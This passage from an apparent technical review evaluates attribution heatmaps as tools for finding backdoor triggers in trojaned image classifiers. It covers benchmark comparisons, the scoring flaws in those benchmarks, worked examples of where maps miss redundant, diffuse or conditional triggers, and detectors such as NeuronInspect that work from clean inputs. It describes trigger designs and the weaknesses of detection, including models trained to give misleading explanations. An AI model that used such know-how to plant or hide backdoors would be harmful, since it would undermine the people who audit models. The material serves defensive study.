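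Four of the seven methods use gradients: the input gradient, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network to get a sharper picture, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM map. The other three methods, occlusion, LIME and feature ablation, change parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. Feature ablation divides the image into a fixed grid of blocks and alters one block at a time.

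To turn a map into a region, Lin and colleagues ran an edge-detection algorithm over it and drew the smallest rectangle that contained all the edges. They computed the overlap between this rectangle and the trigger. They also computed a recovering rate, the share of images that return to their correct class once the original pixels fill the rectangle. These are the recovering rates for the 40 × 40 trigger in the corner:

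| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 45% | 79% | 73% |
| Guided backpropagation | 40% | 91% | 64% |
| Grad-CAM | 13% | 100% | 63% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 45% | 98% | 64% |
| Occlusion | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| Feature ablation | 71% | 94% | 78% |
| LIME | 75% | 68% | 86% |

Grad-CAM is the worst method on VGG-16 and the best on ResNet-50, with the same trigger in the same place. Its recovering rate also varies by architecture on average, from 89% over the twelve ResNet-50 networks to 56% over those based on VGG-16 and 46% over those based on AlexNet. A defense built on Grad-CAM could therefore work well on one classifier and fail on another. No method was consistently best by overlap either, as each of the seven had the highest overlap on at least one of the 18 single-target networks.

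LIME came closest to being the best method overall. On the networks with eight targets, it had the highest recovering rate in 14 of 18 cases, although it tied with occlusion in five of them. Lin and colleagues write that LIME reached 100% for almost all of the networks, but their table shows 100% for only ten. Two of the four cases that LIME lost are weak evidence against it because they seem to rest on only a handful of images each. For VGG-16 with randomly placed shapes, all seven recovering rates are multiples of one quarter, and for ResNet-50 they are all multiples of one seventh.

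LIME does much worse on the overlap scores from the same experiments. Averaged over the 18 networks, it recovered 97% of images but had an overlap of only 0.34, the second lowest of the seven methods. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest overlap, 0.53, and recovered 66%. For triggers that differed in shape, LIME's overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18. If its rectangle contained the whole trigger, the rectangle must have been around six times as large as the trigger. The recovering rate does not penalize oversized rectangles, so they may account for some of LIME's lead on that measure. Lin and colleagues conclude that LIME alone can uncover the entire trigger region, which fits the recovering rates better than the overlaps.

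All of the perturbation methods had higher overlap with the trigger when it was always in the corner. The effect was clearest in occlusion's average recovering rate on the eight-target networks, which fell from 98% for corner triggers to 76% for randomly placed ones. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed step of the sliding window, which may never line up with a randomly placed trigger.

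Larger triggers were harder for most methods to remove. Over the six single-target networks for each size, LIME's average recovering rate fell from 94% for 20-pixel squares to 84% for 40-pixel squares and 67% for 60-pixel squares. Grad-CAM's average went from 67% to 64% to 47%, and occlusion's from 82% to 45% to 48%. Only the input gradient's average stayed about the same, at roughly 74%, which made it the best method for the largest squares. However, its results differed sharply between networks. For corner triggers on VGG-16, its recovering rate fell from 73% to 24% as the square grew, because the highlighted region followed the trigger's edges instead of covering it.

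Lin and colleagues base their conclusion about large triggers mainly on a third score, the share of pixels that still differ from the original photograph after the replacement. This score rises almost automatically with trigger size. A square 60 pixels wide has nine times as many pixels as one 20 pixels wide, so missing the same fraction leaves nine times as many wrong pixels. The recovering rates are better evidence and support a more moderate version of the claim.

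The effect of trigger size is less clear in the networks with eight targets, because the paper gives their triggers as 60 × 60 pixels in a figure caption and 20 × 20 in the discussion of results. If the smaller size is correct, LIME's best results come from the same kind of trigger it did best on in the single-target networks.

The methods also differ greatly in speed. Feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per map on VGG-16, while the gradient methods need only one or two passes through the network. Lin and colleagues used default settings throughout and acknowledge that other settings might have given better maps.

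### The same methods with corrected scoring

*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies three faults in this scoring. The earlier study took absolute values of the gradients for some methods but not others, although a strongly negative gradient also marks an influential pixel. It applied one fixed threshold to every map, which can select a few pixels of one map and most of another. It also scored the rectangle enclosing the highlighted pixels instead of the pixels themselves, so a single stray spot far from the trigger could greatly enlarge the scored area.

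Ya and colleagues corrected all three. Their version takes absolute values everywhere, selects exactly as many top-scoring pixels as the trigger contains, and computes the overlap from those pixels directly. They compared the two procedures on a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs. On each dataset they used two trigger patterns, both in the corner and at random positions. Averaged over the eight combinations, the overlaps were:

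| Method | Original scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Feature ablation | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Input gradient | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.00 |

LIME moved from near last place to first without any change to its maps. Ya and colleagues consider the threshold the most serious of the three faults. The corrected result also counters the suspicion that LIME's recovering rates benefited from large highlighted regions, since every method must highlight the same number of pixels in the corrected test. However, the correction requires the trigger's size, which a defender choosing a threshold doesn't know.

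With corrected scoring, occlusion also no longer did worse on randomly placed triggers. Its overlap was higher at random positions than in the corner for both patterns on both datasets. The images and the network were different, so this doesn't refute the explanation based on the window's step, but the original scoring may well have caused part of the original gap.

In the corrected column, the input gradient and guided backpropagation have the same scores to three decimal places in all eight tests. Two different methods should not match this closely. Guided backpropagation may have run as a plain gradient by mistake, so its score here is best ignored.

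### Twelve trojans and an edge detector

The twelve trojans whose success rates appeared earlier come from a paper that exists in two versions with different attribution tests. The first is Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, and the final one is *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Both plant the following set in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

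| Trigger | Type | Works on | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose |
| Jaguar fur | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog breed) |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler |
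| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin monkey |
| Fork | Natural object | Any image | Cicada |
| Apple | Natural object | Any image | Bucket |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any image | Cellphone |
| Donut | Natural object | Any image | Spoonbill |

Casper and colleagues wanted to test tools meant for people, so they chose triggers that the public would recognize. They later used the same set in a study with human subjects. For the four trojans restricted to one class, they added one correctly labeled cover image for every poisoned image. They varied the color of each patch and added noise. They also blurred its edges so that the network would have to learn the patch and not just a sharp border.

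The attribution test uses only the four patches, because the style triggers have no specific location and the natural objects have no mask marking a stamped area. In the final version of the paper, Casper and colleagues planted the patches in a VGG-19 as well and computed maps for 100 images that carried a patch. They used existing implementations of the attribution methods from the Captum software library and scored each map by its correlation with the patch's mask. The paper reports 16 methods, ten based on gradients and six on perturbations, but its appendix names only nine gradient-based methods, for a total of 15.

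The baseline was a simple edge detector run over the same images, an idea taken from earlier sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues. An edge detector processes only the image, so its output contains no information about what the network has learned. If an attribution method doesn't beat this baseline, the test hasn't shown that its heatmap is more informative about the trojan than the outlines in the image.

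Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The input gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling did somewhat better than the edge detector on average. The remaining methods, including integrated gradients, guided Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, did not. Kernel SHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the sampling method that did better, which suggests that results depend on the settings or the number of samples as well as on the idea behind a method.

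The first version of the paper scored maps on ResNet-50 by their average absolute difference from the mask, with different results. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but most almost never beat a blank map. Occlusion was again the exception. The change in scoring method can explain the reversal. An edge detector draws bright lines all over a photograph, so its map differs from the mask at many pixels. A faint map that misses the patch entirely still scores close to the blank map's 0.082, which is the patch's share of the image, and easily beats the edge detector.

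The blank map is also harder to beat than it sounds. A map with the value 1 on the whole patch and 0.1 everywhere else clearly shows where the trigger is and correlates perfectly with the mask, but its average difference from the mask is 0.092, slightly worse than the blank map's. Casper and colleagues defended the comparison by arguing that a map could beat the blank one by highlighting a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else. They acknowledged that a map can be informative without beating the blank one.

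Correlation is fairer to a map with a faint, even background, but it still penalizes one that marks only part of the patch. If a method gives the value 1 to 100 of the patch's 4,096 pixels and 0 to everything else, all of its highlighted pixels are correct, yet its correlation with the mask is only 0.15. Gradient maps often consist of scattered bright pixels, which may explain some of their low scores. However, the edge detector also marks only part of the patch, and most of the gradient methods still scored no higher than it did on average.

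Occlusion's success here seems to contradict the results of Lin and colleagues, who found it very weak on patches of nearly the same size. With 60 × 60 triggers at random positions, its recovering rate was 9% on VGG-16 and 15% on ResNet-50. Casper and colleagues' trojans also work with the patch anywhere in the image. The window's size and step probably differed between the studies, and so did the scoring, which used a correlation here and therefore did not need the threshold and rectangle that Ya and colleagues criticized. Casper and colleagues warn against relying on occlusion for every kind of flaw, because it is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features that act together.

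### Replacing the top-ranked pixels

Attribution methods do better on BackX, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues that scores nine methods on three datasets without drawing a region. The experimenter ranks the pixels of a triggered image by their attribution scores, replaces the top-ranked ones with the corresponding pixels of the clean image, and observes how the network's prediction changes as more pixels are replaced. A second score, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that have been replaced so far. A good method should rank most of the trigger's pixels near the top, so that the network stops predicting the target class after few replacements.

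Methods that score pixels individually generally did better than Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid blurs the border of a small trigger. Lin and colleagues measured average overlaps of 0.42 to 0.53 for the input gradient, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM on their networks with eight targets, against 0.29 for Grad-CAM. But the recovering rates they measured on ResNet-50 show that a blurred region can help when the aim is to remove the whole trigger.

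Yang and colleagues also varied the trigger's visibility and found that the methods did not locate more visible triggers any better. If attribution maps mostly traced the contrast in a picture, which is the suspicion behind the edge-detector baseline, they should locate a more visible trigger more easily. The result suggests that the maps also depend on something in the network. This evidence is indirect because BackX has no edge detector or other baseline that ignores the network.

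Several design differences make BackX more lenient than the test of Casper and colleagues. BackX ranks pixels and ignores the size of their scores. If the hundred highest pixels all lie on the trigger, the heatmap gets full credit for them, while the correlation in the example above was 0.15. A faint background also does not lower the BackX score as long as it ranks below the trigger.

Yang and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how one processes the raw scores, for instance by taking absolute values, and on which output of the network one explains. They looked for a suitable setup for each method, while Casper and colleagues used standard implementations. Tuning gives a better estimate of how well a method can perform, but the untuned result is closer to what a user would get, unless the tuned settings also work on networks with unknown triggers.

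BackX's scores are also harder to interpret because it has no baseline. They show which of its nine methods is better, but an edge detector might match even a curve that looks good. The choice of methods can't explain BackX's more positive outcome, because it leaves out LIME and occlusion, which did best in the other tests.

Methods that alter parts of the image and measure the effect generally did best in the benchmarks. Occlusion came first in one and LIME in another, and the two had the highest recovering rates on the networks with eight targets. This may partly reflect the task, since a method that covers one region at a time is well suited to detecting a trigger that sits in one compact patch and works on its own. None of the benchmarks scored heatmaps for a trigger that filters the whole image, so they give no reason to expect the same ranking for that kind of trigger.

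### Whether the trigger is the whole correct answer

All of these benchmarks treat the trigger's region as the correct map. This is partly justified, because the stamped image differs from the original only in the trigger and the network classified the original correctly, so something in that region changed the output. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a yellow square made a network classify a photograph of a harvester as a tench (a fish), but the map highlighted the hay, so it missed the cause of the error regardless of how it is scored.

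The assumption that every pixel of the trigger matters is less safe. Lin and colleagues show an AlexNet example in which the rectangle covered nearly all of a small trigger, but the few pixels left over still produced the target class. Ya and colleagues point out that if the network has learned only one part of the trigger, a map that highlights just that part is correct, but it will overlap little with the full trigger and look like a failure.

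Ya and colleagues tested whether patterns other than the trigger also activate a trojan. They took networks trained with a white square and searched by optimization for 1,000 other patterns that lead to the same target class. Many of these lay far from the original square and produced the target class more strongly than the square did. When they stamped three such patterns per dataset on test images and scored the heatmaps against them, the ranking of the attribution methods changed. LIME's average overlap fell from 0.96 to 0.26, and occlusion ranked first with 0.47.

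These results show that a benchmark's ranking depends on the pattern the experimenter stamps. They are weaker evidence about what the trojaned network learned from its trigger, because some of the patterns may be adversarial examples. Also, if an image contains only the white square, the square isn't the wrong answer just because another pattern exists elsewhere. A stronger objection to the scoring is that part of the trigger may be enough to activate the trojan.

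Pixels outside the trigger can also affect the output. The green star triggers the output "orangutan" only when it appears on a wallet, so a faithful map should highlight some of the wallet too. Correlating the map with the patch's mask counts this as an error. The strawberry on red wolves has the same problem, so the masks for two of the four patches in the test omit relevant pixels. The blurred edges add a smaller error, because a binary mask gives a nearly transparent pixel at the border the same weight as one in the center.

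For a universal patch, the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the trigger is a safer measure than the share of the trigger that is highlighted. If the first is high and the second is low, the network may just be using part of the patch. Replacement tests avoid some of this difficulty because they measure the network's response instead of comparing shapes. Such checks are also needed for language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features in a trojaned language model that had high attribution scores but did not control the trojan when the experimenters intervened on them.

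Ya and colleagues tried to change the network so that the assumption would hold. Their training alternates between two steps. The first searches for the pattern that activates the trojan most effectively while differing as much as possible from the real trigger. The second trains the network to ignore that pattern while still classifying clean images correctly and responding to the real trigger. After many rounds, few patterns other than the real trigger should activate the trojan, which makes the trigger's region a better reference for scoring heatmaps.

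A drawback of these tests is that they require a network with an unusually precise trojan. Casper and colleagues caution that even ordinary planted trojans may be easier to find than the flaws networks acquire by accident, because poisoning tends to create a strong link between trigger and output. There is therefore little reason to trust a method on subtler flaws if it misses a planted patch, and even a method that finds the patch may miss those flaws.

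## Why a heatmap can miss the trigger

Attribution methods often miss a visible trigger, even on images chosen because they contain one. Some causes lie in how a method computes its map, such as a vanishing gradient, an overly coarse grid or a badly chosen baseline, and a better method or setting can correct for these. Other causes would remain even if the computation were perfect. A heatmap explains a single image by scoring its locations, so it can't describe a trigger that has no particular location or one that works only together with something else in the image. Someone can also train a model so that its explanations mislead, as Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods.

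### When part of the trigger is enough

Suppose a trigger consists of two pixels, t₁ and t₂, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the network's score for the target class is

f = min(1, t₁ + t₂)

Either pixel alone produces the full score. With both present, the sum is 2, and a small change to either pixel leaves f at 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing one pixel also leaves f at 1, so occlusion with a one-pixel window gives both pixels a score of zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behavior to illustrate saturation, where the output has reached its maximum and no longer responds to small changes in the inputs.

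Integrated gradients solves this case. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both pixels have the same value s, and the score is min(1, 2s). The gradient for each pixel is 1 until s reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each pixel gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the full score. Shapley values give the same answer, because a pixel adds 1 if it is revealed first and 0 if it is revealed second, which averages to 0.5.

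LIME's result depends on its settings. There are four possible copies of the image, and if they all count equally, the linear model gives each pixel a weight of 0.5. But LIME counts copies closer to the original more, so the copy with both pixels hidden may count for almost nothing. The other three copies all have a score of 1, so the pixel weights then fall toward zero.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) measured the effect of saturation in small recurrent networks with adjustable saturation. Near full saturation, multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant of the gradient map, produced a heatmap of zeros, while integrated gradients performed much better. The networks read short strings of letters, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it affects image classifiers.

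Redundancy also causes trouble after a method has found the trigger. If any 100 pixels of a 20 × 20 trigger are enough to activate the trojan fully, integrated gradients correctly gives each of the 400 pixels an equal share of the attribution, but removing 300 of them leaves the trojan fully active. Something like this probably happened in the AlexNet example from Lin and colleagues, where a few leftover pixels still produced the target class. They conclude that repairing inputs using heatmaps is difficult, and cite SentiNet and Februus as defenses that face this problem. A better attribution method can restore the missing scores, but the defender still has to remove nearly the whole trigger.

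### Coarse grids and misplaced windows

One cell of Grad-CAM's 7 × 7 grid in ResNet-50 covers 1,024 pixels of the image, while a trigger of 20 × 20 pixels has 400. Even if Grad-CAM highlights only the cell that contains the trigger, the overlap is 400/1,024, or 0.39. A trigger at a random position fits inside a single cell only about one time in five. If its center lies where four cells meet, highlighting all four gives the best possible overlap, 0.10.

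Lin and colleagues measured an even lower overlap, 0.16, on ResNet-50 for a trigger of this size in the corner, although replacing the highlighted region restored the correct class every time. They found that the region covered the whole trigger, so it must have contained about 2,500 pixels, the area of two or three cells. Stretching the grid to the size of the image blurs each cell into its neighbors, which may explain the extra area. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM highlighted only a small area inside the trigger.

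A user can get a finer grid by choosing an earlier layer. *Explainability Matters* (2021) planted a trigger in medical X-ray images and found that Grad-CAM located it more precisely from a middle layer than from the last one. The paper attributes this to trigger pixels being low-level features, which earlier layers may detect better. In ResNet-50, moving from the 7 × 7 grid to the earlier 14 × 14 grid raises the best possible overlap for the corner trigger from 0.39 to 0.64. But the choice of layer can also make a defense worse, as the reimplementation of Februus shows.

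Heatmaps can miss the trigger for reasons other than low resolution. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) tested convolutional networks with Grad-CAM and with Full-Gradient, a method that produces sharper maps. The brightest region did not include the trigger patch, even on images where the attack succeeded. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, a different method highlighted the patch sharply. Because both the architecture and the method differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The trojans were also unusual in that the fine-tuning data did not contain the visible trigger.

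Methods that cover parts of the image can also miss a trigger that is split between those parts. A 20 × 20 trigger may lie where four of feature ablation's blocks meet, with 100 of its pixels in each. If any 100 pixels are enough to activate the trojan, altering one block leaves 300 in place, and all four blocks score zero. The same trigger inside a single block would give that block the full score. Lin and colleagues give this explanation for the weaker results of both feature ablation and occlusion on randomly placed triggers.

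A defender using occlusion can make sure the window covers the whole trigger at some point by making it at least k + s − 1 pixels wide, where k is the trigger's width and s is the number of pixels the window moves at each step. For a 20-pixel trigger and a step of 8, that means 27 pixels. But the defender doesn't know k and has to try several sizes, and a larger window also covers more of the object being classified.

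LIME and Shapley sampling hide several segments at once, so they can remove all four parts of a divided trigger. If LIME hides each segment with probability one half, about one copy in sixteen lacks all four parts. This may be one reason LIME did well in the benchmarks.

### The sign, the baseline and the output

Many triggers contain both light and dark pixels. Consider a white pixel x₁ = 1 next to a black pixel x₂ = 0, in a network that responds to the contrast between them:

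f = x₁ − x₂

Both pixels matter equally, but the scores depend on how the user sets up the method:

| Map | White pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with its sign | +1 | −1 |
| Absolute value of the gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, gray baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A heatmap of positive gradients alone shows only half of a checkerboard trigger. Taking absolute values restores the other half, but it also highlights pixels elsewhere that lower the target class's score. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for gradient maps, since Yang and colleagues found that absolute values improved all three gradient-based methods they tested, on all three datasets. Grad-CAM's results hardly changed. Taking absolute values mattered less for integrated gradients and its relatives when the images were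 darker on average.

The baseline is the more important choice for integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images, and recommend a blurred or average image instead. However, blurring leaves the middle of a plain area unchanged. If the trigger is a plain square of 60 × 60 pixels and the blur reaches 10 pixels, the central 40 × 40 pixels, or 44% of the trigger, equal the baseline and get a score of zero.

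The ideal baseline would be the same photograph without the trigger, because every pixel outside the trigger would then get a score of zero. But anyone who had that photograph could find the trigger by subtracting one image from the other, without using the network.

Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave most features opposite signs for the same model and input. They argue that this is not a failure if researchers state their baseline, because results from different baselines are answers to different questions. That defense is fair, but it is little help to someone searching for an unknown trigger, who needs a baseline that differs from the trigger and can't check whether it does. Averaging over several baselines reduces the risk of missing the trigger. In the example above, averaging over the black and white baselines gives each pixel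 0.5. Yang and colleagues also found that recalibrating the scores with better-chosen baselines consistently improved this family of methods.

Whether a heatmap shows the trigger also depends on which output the user chooses to explain. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose there are only two classes, the target class's logit stays at 3, and the trigger lowers the true class's logit from 8 to −2. The target's probability then rises from 0.7% to 99.3%. A map of the target's probability attributes the whole increase to the trigger, but a map of its logit attributes nothing to the trigger because that logit didn't change. Conversely, a pixel that adds 5 to both logits shows up in the logit map but has no effect on the probabilities.

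In Yang and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM and similar methods generally did better with probabilities, and integrated gradients and similar methods did better with logits. The difference shrank as the number of classes grew.

Casper and colleagues warn that some of their published heatmaps are misleading because they capped the highest values, which hides differences among the brightest pixels. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report any such step, including smoothing and recoloring. Two ways to treat signs, two outputs and three baselines already allow twelve maps of the same image, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to choose among them.

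### Triggers spread over the whole image

Blended, warping and filter triggers make small changes almost everywhere. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured how much different triggers change small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for every pixel. Dividing the total change by the largest single change gives the smallest number of values that the trigger could have altered:

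| Trigger | Total change | Largest single change | Values altered, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.3 | 0.839 | 16 (0.5%) |
| Blended picture | 232 | 0.191 | 1,215 (40%) |
| Warping | 55.3 | 0.177 | 313 (10%) |
| Reduced color palette | 24.3 | 0.020 | 1,240 (40%) |

The last trigger changes no value by more than 2% of the full range, but it changes at least 75 times as many values as the patch might.

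A heatmap divides the credit for such a trigger among so many pixels that each one looks unimportant. Suppose a filter adds 10 to the target class's score, shared equally among the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, and a dog's face of 32 × 32 pixels adds 1. The filter contributes about 0.0002 per pixel and the face about 0.001. Per pixel, the face contributes about five times as much as the filter, although the filter's total contribution is ten times as large. The scores are all correct, but anyone looking for the brightest area will pick the dog's face and miss the trigger.

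A more precise map wouldn't solve this. If a sepia filter and a blue tint each act equally on every pixel, the correct map for both is uniform, so no attribution method can tell the two trojans apart by location. To identify the filter, a method would have to score something other than location, such as colors, textures or the network's internal features. MISA's hidden-layer test takes this approach and caught most inputs with an Instagram filter, but it doesn't identify the filter either.

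Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found a similar weakness outside trojan research. They trained models to rely on an artifact in the training data, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to a user who didn't know what to look for. Attribution maps and the two other kinds of explanation they tested were ineffective, especially for artifacts such as a blurred background. The maps could also suggest that a model relied on an artifact when it did not.

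*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations carry significant information about whether a model relies on a spurious signal, but that people often can't see it. A program that compares heatmaps could therefore detect a difference that a person would miss, although this would not by itself reveal the cause.

Yang and colleagues report a seemingly stronger counterexample. On small images, methods that score individual pixels did very well against faint, input-specific triggers. Replacing the top-ranked pixels with clean ones disabled the trojan. But the researchers left the larger ImageNet photographs out of this test because replacing even randomly chosen pixels there easily disabled the trigger. A defender can evidently break some faint triggers without locating them, so disabling one is weak evidence that the map was right.

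### Triggers that need a second feature

The green star in Casper and colleagues' set works only on wallets. They included such triggers because some failures of neural networks come from new combinations of features instead of a single confusing one. Let s be 1 if the star is present and w be 1 if the wallet is present. The score is then

f = s · w

which is 1 only when both are there. This is the opposite of the redundant trigger, where either pixel was enough. The scores for both cases, with both parts present, are:

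| Method | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion of one part at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values, which handled redundancy correctly, produce the same map in both columns. They divide the total fairly among the parts but don't show how the parts combine. Occlusion distinguishes the two cases, but it gives the redundant trigger a score of zero, and in the other column its scores add up to 2 for an output of 1.

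A network may also respond to the weaker of the two features, computing min(s, w) instead of the product. If the evidence for the star is 1 and that for the wallet is 0.9, integrated gradients gives the wallet 0.9 and the star nothing. If the numbers are swapped, the star gets everything. A slight change in the photograph can therefore move all the credit from one object to the other. Shrikumar and colleagues found the same problem with the simpler version of DeepLIFT, their own attribution method, and added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately to better approximate Shapley values. This fixes the uneven split, but the scores still can't show that both features are necessary.

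To find that out, one has to remove the parts separately and together and compute

f(both) − f(star only) − f(wallet only) + f(neither)

This interaction score is 1 if both parts are needed, −1 if either is enough, and 0 if their effects add up. Testing all 1,225 pairs of 50 segments is feasible, but the pixels of a 224 × 224 image form about 1.26 billion pairs. The result is a list of pairs instead of a heatmap. A condition involving three features would require testing triples.

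When SentiNet subtracts the regions that support a competing class, it can discard an object that the trigger needs. Suppose a star activates the trojan only when a wallet is also in the image. If the competing class is "wallet", the subtraction removes the wallet and leaves the star, which has no effect when pasted onto a photograph of a dog.

Even a correct interaction score describes only one photograph. It can show that the star's effect depends on the brown leather object beneath it, but not whether the network requires a wallet, a leather surface or just the color brown. To find out, the user has to place the star on other wallets and on other brown objects.

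## Detecting a trojaned model from clean inputs

A buyer who inspects a network before using it normally has no image that contains the trigger, and so lacks the contrast between clean and triggered images that makes attribution informative at run time. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the heatmaps of 100 clean images with those of the same images stamped with the trigger. For the target class of a trojaned network, the two heatmaps differed by 8.52% on average, against 0.12% for a network without the trojan. With only clean images, the buyer must look for signs of the trojan in how the network handles them.

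A trojan may leave traces in the heatmaps of clean images because an attribution method can produce a heatmap for any class, not just the one the network predicted. Suppose a network has learned that a white square in the corner means "speed limit". Brightening the corner of a clean stop sign image may then slightly raise the speed-limit score, so the speed-limit heatmap would highlight that corner in many clean images.

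Whether a heatmap of a clean image reveals the trigger depends on how sharply the network responds to the trigger. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(t₁ + … + t₉ − 8) from nine trigger pixels in a corner of the image, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). On a clean image where these pixels sum to 2, the neuron's output and gradient are both zero, so the heatmap shows nothing in the corner. If the neuron subtracts 1 instead of 8, it is already active on the clean image, and its gradient is nonzero for all nine pixels.

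### Heatmaps for every possible class

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) builds a detector on this idea. For each clean image, it computes one heatmap per class from the input gradient of the class's raw score instead of its probability. It discards negative gradients during backpropagation, which leaves the pixels that would raise the score.

NeuronInspect then computes three numbers for each class:

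- Sparseness is the sum of all values in the heatmap. It is low when the map highlights few pixels.
- Smoothness is the sum of the absolute values that remain after a Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbors. It is low when the highlighted pixels form a compact area.
- Persistence compares the maps of different images. The method turns each map into black and white, combines the maps with the XOR operation and counts the white pixels left. For two images, these are the pixels highlighted in only one of them.

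Huang and colleagues expect all three numbers to be unusually low for the target class. However, the formula for persistence makes sense only for an even number of images. It combines the maps with XOR, which keeps the pixels highlighted in an odd number of them, so three identical maps would leave the whole highlighted area in place, as if they differed.

A weighted sum of the three numbers gives each class k a score fₖ, and an outlier test compares the classes:

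anomaly index of k = |fₖ − m| / median of |fⱼ − m| over all classes j

where m is the median score. If five classes score 4, 10, 11, 12 and 13, the median is 11, the median deviation is 1, and the class with a score of 4 has an index of 7. NeuronInspect flags a class if its score is below the median and its index exceeds 2.

The tests used networks that classify handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The baseline was Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method.

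| Test | NeuronInspect | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, four trigger sizes | Index 3.64 to 6.67, correct in 4 of 4 | Not reported |
| Traffic signs, 20 combinations of pattern, position and size | Index 3.04 to 4.03, correct in 20 of 20 | Index 1.42 to 2.97, correct in 11 of 20 |
| Traffic signs, faint trigger over the whole image | Index 2.24, correct | Index 1.44, missed |
| Traffic signs, no trojan | Index 1.34 | Index 1.42 |
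| Running time, traffic signs | 54 seconds | 557 seconds |

A result counts as correct here if the method flagged the target class and no other. Neural Cleanse was correct for 11 of the 12 triggers up to 10 × 10 pixels and for none of the 8 larger ones. Large triggers are difficult for it because it has to reconstruct them, which NeuronInspect doesn't do.

These results are less secure than they look in the table. Huang and colleagues used a single target class per dataset, and they weighted the three numbers differently for digits and traffic signs. A defender without known trojans would have no basis for choosing the weights. They also report only one trojan-free network per dataset, so the false alarm rate is practically unknown. It could be high, because the test examines many classes at once. If a clean network's scores followed a bell curve, about 9% would fall below the median with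 an index above 2 by chance. With 43 traffic signs, that means about four wrongly flagged classes per network. The test raised no alarm on the one trojan-free traffic-sign network, but one network is too few to estimate the rate.

On one traffic-sign network, Huang and colleagues also tested each measure separately. Sparseness and smoothness did not detect the trojan, with indices of 1.73 and 1.36 respectively. Persistence flagged the target class but also flagged two classes that were not targets. Only the combination of measures flagged the target class and no others, which makes the choice of weights more important.

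NeuronInspect failed an independent test by Pang and colleagues, who ran it on networks trojaned by eight attacks, with ten networks per attack. The target class's average anomaly index was between 0.41 and 1.28, below the detection threshold of 2 for every attack. Neural Cleanse exceeded the threshold on six of the eight. NeuronInspect was still faster, taking 46 seconds compared with about 1,800 for Neural Cleanse.

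The settings may explain part of the failure. Pang and colleagues gave sparseness and smoothness only a hundred-thousandth of the weight of persistence. They also set the threshold for turning maps into black and white to zero, so any pixel with a positive value counted as highlighted. Better settings might have made the method work, but a defender would have to find them without knowing the trojan.

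### Neurons that support a class the network did not predict

A team at the research institute SRI International moved the search from pixels to neurons. The method in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* examines the next-to-last layer, whose activations zᵢ determine the score of class k through

fₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ·zᵢ + bₖ

Given a clean image of a stop sign, the method measures how much each neuron contributes to "speed limit" and to every other class the network did not predict. The SRI team calls these scores counterfactual attributions. The simpler of the method's two versions multiplies gradient by activation, so neuron i's score for class k is wₖᵢ·zᵢ. The other version uses integrated gradients. The method then averages the scores over the clean images to rank the neurons for each class. The team calls neurons that consistently score high for a trojan's target class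 "ghost neurons".

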